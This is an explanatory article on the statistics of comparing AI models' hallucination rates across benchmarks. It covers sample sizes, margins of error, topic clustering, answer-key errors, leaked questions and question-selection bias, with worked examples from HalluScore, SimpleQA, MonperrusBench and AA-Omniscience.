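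Fable's accuracy on AA-Omniscience could fall by up to nine points if the 9% of questions that went to Opus 4.8 were counted as failures. Artificial Analysis now labels each result for the newer Fable 5.2 with its effort setting and the words "Default Fallback", which is more detail than most other published rates include.

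## How many questions and topics does a fair comparison need?

Distinguishing a model that hallucinates on 30% of questions from one that hallucinates on 20% takes about 290 questions per model, or roughly half as many if both models answer the same questions. The questions should also cover dozens of topics, because extra questions on the same few topics add little information. Comparing vendors is harder, since one vendor's models can differ from each other as much as they differ from a rival's.

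### Margins of error

The questions in a test are a sample of all those that someone could have asked, so the measured rate differs from the true one by chance. If a model gives false answers to a share p of n unrelated questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a hallucination rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 13 points with 50 questions, 6 with 200 and 3 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

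A comparison of two models has to allow for the error in both rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 30% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290 questions

Detecting a gap between 30% and 25% takes about 1,250.

This calculation assumes that the two models answer different questions. Most benchmarks ask every model the same ones, so an unusually hard set raises both rates and affects the gap much less. Suppose both models are wrong on 15% of the questions, only the weaker model is wrong on another 15%, and only the stronger one is wrong on 5%. The sum in the brackets, 0.37, then becomes the share of questions on which only one model is wrong, minus the square of the gap. This is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, so about 150 questions are enough.

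*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) had people check the answers of 17 models to 827 questions in Arabic. Claude Opus 4 hallucinated facts on 273 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 296, a gap of 2.8 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, that gap would have a margin of error of 4.6 points and mean very little. But the published overlap between their errors implies that both models hallucinated on 217 questions, only Opus on 56 and only Sonnet on 79. Accounting for this overlap reduces the margin to 2.7 points, which makes the result borderline. This calculation requires more than each model's overall rate, so testers should publish results for each question or at least the overlaps.

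Comparing many models also produces false alarms. Seventeen models make 136 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about seven of those pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

### The guessing rate rests on fewer questions

The guessing rate, g, has a wider margin of error than the size of the test suggests, because it is calculated only from the questions a model didn't get right. A model that answers 90% of 200 questions correctly has 20 left. If it guesses on half of those, its g is 50%, with a margin of 22 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take a test of about 3,800 questions.

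This problem is worse for better models because they miss fewer questions. On the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 misses about 630, so its g of 57% has a margin of about 4 points. Gemini 4 Argon misses about 1,560, and its g of 4% has a margin of 1 point. The gap between them is far too large to be chance. But a company that tested Fable on 200 questions of similar difficulty would estimate g from about 42 misses, with a margin of 15 points.

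Asking both models the same questions helps less here, because each model's g depends on a different set of missed questions.

### Topics count for more than questions

The margins so far assume that errors on different questions are independent. Errors on the same topic usually aren't, since a model trained on little text about Colombian towns will probably get several questions about them wrong. The within-topic correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. If a model's error rate is 30% and ρ is 0.1, an error on one question raises the chance of an error on another from the same topic to 37%.

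With m questions on each topic, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 10 topics of 20 questions each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 200 questions then carry as much information as 69 unrelated ones, and the margin of error on a rate of 30% grows from 6 percentage points to 11.

| Topics | Questions per topic | Total questions | Equivalent unrelated questions |
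|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 69 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 143 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 182 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between questions on the same topic, ten topics give no more information than 100 unrelated questions, however many questions the testers write. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the real figure varies from test to test. The design effect matters only if the topics are meant to represent a wider range of topics, so a hospital that cares about ten particular diseases and tests all ten can ignore it.

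The original SimpleQA contains clusters of questions on the same narrow topic. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, eight about vehicle registration codes in India and seven about episodes of *South Park*. Keeping only one question per source page cut the set from 4,326 questions to 3,095. Almost a third of the original questions (32.8%) asked for a date, so a model that is bad at dates would do worse on SimpleQA than on a more varied test.

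Municipalities are a particularly hard topic. Li compared how often models correctly recalled different kinds of fact, adjusting for how many language editions of Wikipedia covered the subject. Models recalled the founding years of journals 20 points more often than expected, and those of places 31 points less often. The likely reason is again how often training text states the fact.

A hard topic can change the ranking only if it lowers some models' scores more than others'. Two models in *HalluScore* have different weak spots, and the table shows the percentage of questions on which each one hallucinated. "Misleading" questions contain a trap, such as asking when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule.

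| Model | All 827 questions | Misleading (360) | Arab culture (308) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 | 71 | 63 |
| Qwen3 235B | 59 | 54 | 77 |

Qwen and Llama are nearly level overall, but Qwen would have led by 17 points on a test of only misleading questions, and Llama by 14 points on a test of only cultural questions. Both gaps are much larger than their margins of error, so more questions of the same kind would only have made the tester more confident in a one-sided result.

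Something similar may have happened to Allam, a model built for Arabic. On Alansari and Luqman's earlier 200-question test, AraHalluEval, Allam did about as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. On *HalluScore* it hallucinated on 69% of the questions, against 41% for GPT-4o and 58% for R1. With 200 questions, the gap between two models has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so chance might explain much of the change relative to R1 but not the gap with GPT-4o. The kind of question is a better explanation, since Alansari and Luqman built the newer test around false premises, wordplay and obscure facts.

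### One man's biography

The extreme case is a test with a single topic. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, sent models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements about himself in each answer. The abstract gives 29 models, but the full ranking lists 33. Grouped by developer, the results are:

| Developer | Models | Models with no errors | Errors per model |
|---|---|---|---|
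| OpenAI | 13 | 6 | 0 to 10 or more |
| Anthropic | 7 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| Google | 6 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | 4 and 9 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0 | 4 and 7 |
| Alibaba, Moonshot and the Allen Institute for AI | 1 each | 0 | 5 to 8 |

One strength of the test is that Monperrus knows the right answers. He received his doctorate in 2008, so he could tell that models giving 2007 or 2009 were wrong. He could also reject claims that outsiders would find hard to check, such as Grok 4's statement that he enjoys photography. The results show that particular models invented awards, employers and research tools for him.

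Claims about one man can't show how often the models hallucinate about other people. Even if errors in a biography had a correlation of only 0.1, no number of claims about him would give more information than ten unrelated claims. The true correlation is probably higher, because a model trained on his website will get most of his career right, while one that wasn't may get most of it wrong.

Monperrus is also an unusual subject because he knows of nobody else with his name, which is partly why he chose himself. Li found that, after allowing for citations, models recognised computer scientists with uniquely spelled names 45% of the time, but those with common East Asian surnames only 23%. Monperrus's biography is therefore likely to be easier for models than that of an equally prominent researcher who shares a name with others.

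The error counts also aren't rates, because they don't adjust for answer length. The longest answer, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, and a longer answer has more opportunities for mistakes. A model can make no errors because it learned a lot about him or because it wrote very little. Gemma 3 1B, a tiny model, made two errors and Gemini 3 Pro made four, but few people would conclude from this that Gemma is more reliable.

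The five "providers" named in the abstract can't be used to compare vendors, because two of them, HuggingFace and OpenRouter, host models from many developers. For example, OpenRouter supplied both Claude Opus 4.5, which made no errors, and Grok 4, which made nine.

Monperrus proposes extending the test to more people, which would fix its main weakness. Distinguishing a model that makes errors in 30% of biographies from one that makes errors in 20% would take about 150 people, each checking an answer from every model. Judge models could do some of the checking. When he gave Gemini 3 Pro a list of known false statements, it found 88% of those present, and 99% of the statements it flagged were real errors. But a judge using such a list can't catch errors that aren't on it.

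### Several models from one vendor

Results from several models by the same vendor are not independent evidence, because the models may share training data, post-training methods or even weights. Related models also sometimes give the same wrong answers. In *HalluScore*, 62% of the questions that at least one of the two Claude models got wrong were ones that both got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 21%. Some of the overlap comes from questions that are hard for every model, but GPT-5's overlap with most other models was below 35%.

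Models from the same developer can also differ widely. In *HalluScore*, OpenAI's four models hallucinated on 25% (GPT-5), 41% (GPT-4o), 46% (o4-mini) and 80% (o3) of the questions, an average of 48%. Treating the 3,308 answers as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 2 points, which is right for the average of those four models on similar questions. An estimate for OpenAI's models in general has a margin of about 37 points, because the sample is only four models. Leaving out o3 alone would lower the average to 38%.

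The choice of models also affects the comparison. OpenAI's 13 entries in MonperrusBench include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which date from 2023, while Anthropic's seven are all newer. A fairer comparison would match models by release date and price, and repeat this over several generations. Its results would still describe only past models, because guessing rates can change sharply from one release to the next.

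### Asking the same question again

Another source of error is that models can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Repeating a test reduces this error but not the error from the choice of questions. Suppose a model always fails 20% of questions, fails another 20% half the time, and never fails the rest. On 200 questions asked once, its measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of 6.4 points. Repeating those questions endlessly would reduce the margin to 5.5 points, while asking 400 different questions once would reduce it to 4.5.

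Artificial Analysis runs the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience once per model, but it runs the 40 problems from CritPt, a science test, five times. The repeats make the CritPt score steadier, although it still depends on the same 40 problems. Li did not repeat his questions. He set the models' temperature to 0, which should make their answers repeatable, but he notes that many providers don't guarantee this.

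Measuring consistency requires asking the same questions repeatedly. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The models answered many of them accurately, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. In a few cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

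A test on a single day would have missed such changes. But daily repetition can make a test look much larger than it is. The audit covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Asking the same 22 questions every day for 70 days would give 1,540 answers per model. If those answers were independent, a 30% rate would have a margin of about 2 points. For comparing models on civic questions in general, the sample is closer to 22, with a margin of 19 points.

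*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of consistency that Google DeepMind built. The test has 544 easy tasks, grouped into 136 families of four similar tasks. In one task, the model must look at a picture and count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a family only if it gets all four tasks right on each of four tries.

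The five leading models got 96–98% of the tasks right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in just 61% of families. The errors must therefore be concentrated on particular tasks, as in the example above. The weakest of the 18 models solved far more families at least once than it solved every time, a gap of 80 points.

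Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with just over 92%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. This means the best model failed one in thirteen question families, each with 16 chances to fail, though Rojas reads it as one in thirteen easy questions. With 136 families, the margin of error on the top score could be as much as 4.5 points. The exam shows how many failures a single try can miss, but it is weak evidence of how often these models invent facts, since 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception tasks.

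### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

A larger sample doesn't help if the reference answers are wrong. After balancing the topics in SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 56.5%. Accepting a range of values for numerical answers, such as any longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022, raised it to 58.4%. Faults in the test had probably lowered the model's score by about four points.

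Li found similar faults when he audited the questions he had taken from Wikidata. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gives 2017. Wikidata also credited the sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry that cast it instead of to Giacometti. Li made 119 changes, most of them to questions that were too vague, such as one about when "Putnam" was founded that didn't specify which Putnam.

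Wikidata's reliability depended heavily on the kind of fact. In about 120 checks against the web, it was right for roughly 95% of founding years but only 25% of company headquarters. The headquarters were often wrong because the company had moved.

Wrong reference answers distort the guessing rate, g, most for strong models. Suppose 5% of the reference answers in a 200-question test are wrong, and a model knows the answers to 180 questions and guesses wrong on 10 of the other 20. Its true g is 50%. The wrong reference answers turn about nine of its right answers into errors, so the test records 19 wrong answers among 29 missed questions, a g of 66%. For a model that knows only 30% of the answers and guesses wrong on half of the rest, the same faults raise g from 50% to 51%.

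If 2% of the reference answers in AA-Omniscience v1.1 were wrong, Claude Fable 5.2's true g would be about 54% instead of 57%. That three-point difference wouldn't close the gap with Google's models, but it is nearly as large as the margin of error from sampling.

Leaked questions have the opposite effect. The questions and answers in SimpleQA are public, so a model may have trained on them and appear to know facts it would otherwise have missed. SimpleQA Verified has the same problem because its questions come from SimpleQA. Li writes that his questions should stay private, yet the same paper announces the release of the full set. His method for generating questions is a better safeguard. He says it can produce a new set about different subjects in a few hours. As another safeguard, Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and checks whether models do better on the published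 ones.

Access to sources can also differ between vendors. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because the websites behind them restrict how AI companies may use their pages. Keeping those questions could have penalised vendors that respected the restrictions.

### Choosing questions that models fail

Test writers often keep only the questions that some model got wrong, since easy questions don't distinguish between good models. This biases the comparison against whichever models they used. For example, two equally good models might each fail 300 of 1,000 candidate questions, with 150 failures in common. If the testers keep only the 300 that the first model failed, its error rate on the finished test is 100% and the other model's is 50%. Asking the first model the same questions again would lower its rate a little, because some of its errors were due to chance.

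The original SimpleQA questions were selected for being difficult using only OpenAI's models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferring questions that all three failed and dropping some that all three answered. This spreads the disadvantage across three vendors but does not affect others, such as DeepSeek and xAI.

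Selecting questions by how many models fail them can favour a vendor even when many models take part. For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman tried 1,153 questions on 17 models, kept the 327 that at least three models failed, and then ranked the same 17 models. This rule dropped any question that only the two Claude models failed, but kept any that three of the four Arabic models failed, even if no other model did. The question writers added the other 500 questions later, without looking at individual models' answers to the earlier ones. Comparing each model's hallucination rate on the two sets of questions would show how much the selection affected the ranking.

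Kelly and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The exam was therefore less likely to include tasks that only OpenAI's models tend to fail, which may have helped them take the top two places. The effect is probably small if most of the failures came from the weakest of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

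Selecting questions that a model fails also selects questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys and a model answers 80% of the others correctly. It will appear to fail 224 questions, 30 of which (13%) have wrong keys. In Li's audit, the questions whose answers he corrected had all been in the hardest tier, made up of questions that none of his reference models could answer. After the correction, they moved down two tiers.

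### Reading a cross-vendor table

These checks catch most of the problems:

- **Questions.** On 200 unrelated questions, two models with rates near 30% should be about 9 points apart before the gap means much. A question-by-question comparison can bring this down to about 6.
- **Missed questions.** For a guessing rate, multiply the number of questions by 1 − C and use the result as the sample size.
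- **Topics.** Count the separate subjects or source pages. If there are fewer than about 40, look for results by topic and see whether the order of the models changes.
- **Answer key.** Look for a check of the reference answers, especially for questions that every strong model "failed", and find out whether the questions are public.
- **Selection.** Find out which models the testers used to pick hard questions, and be wary of comparisons between those models and others.
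- **Runs and settings.** Treat repeated answers to one question as one question, and check that the effort setting, search access and judge were the same for every model.
- **Vendors.** Make sure that the rows are developers and not hosting services, then compare models of similar age and price. One model per vendor supports a conclusion about that model only.
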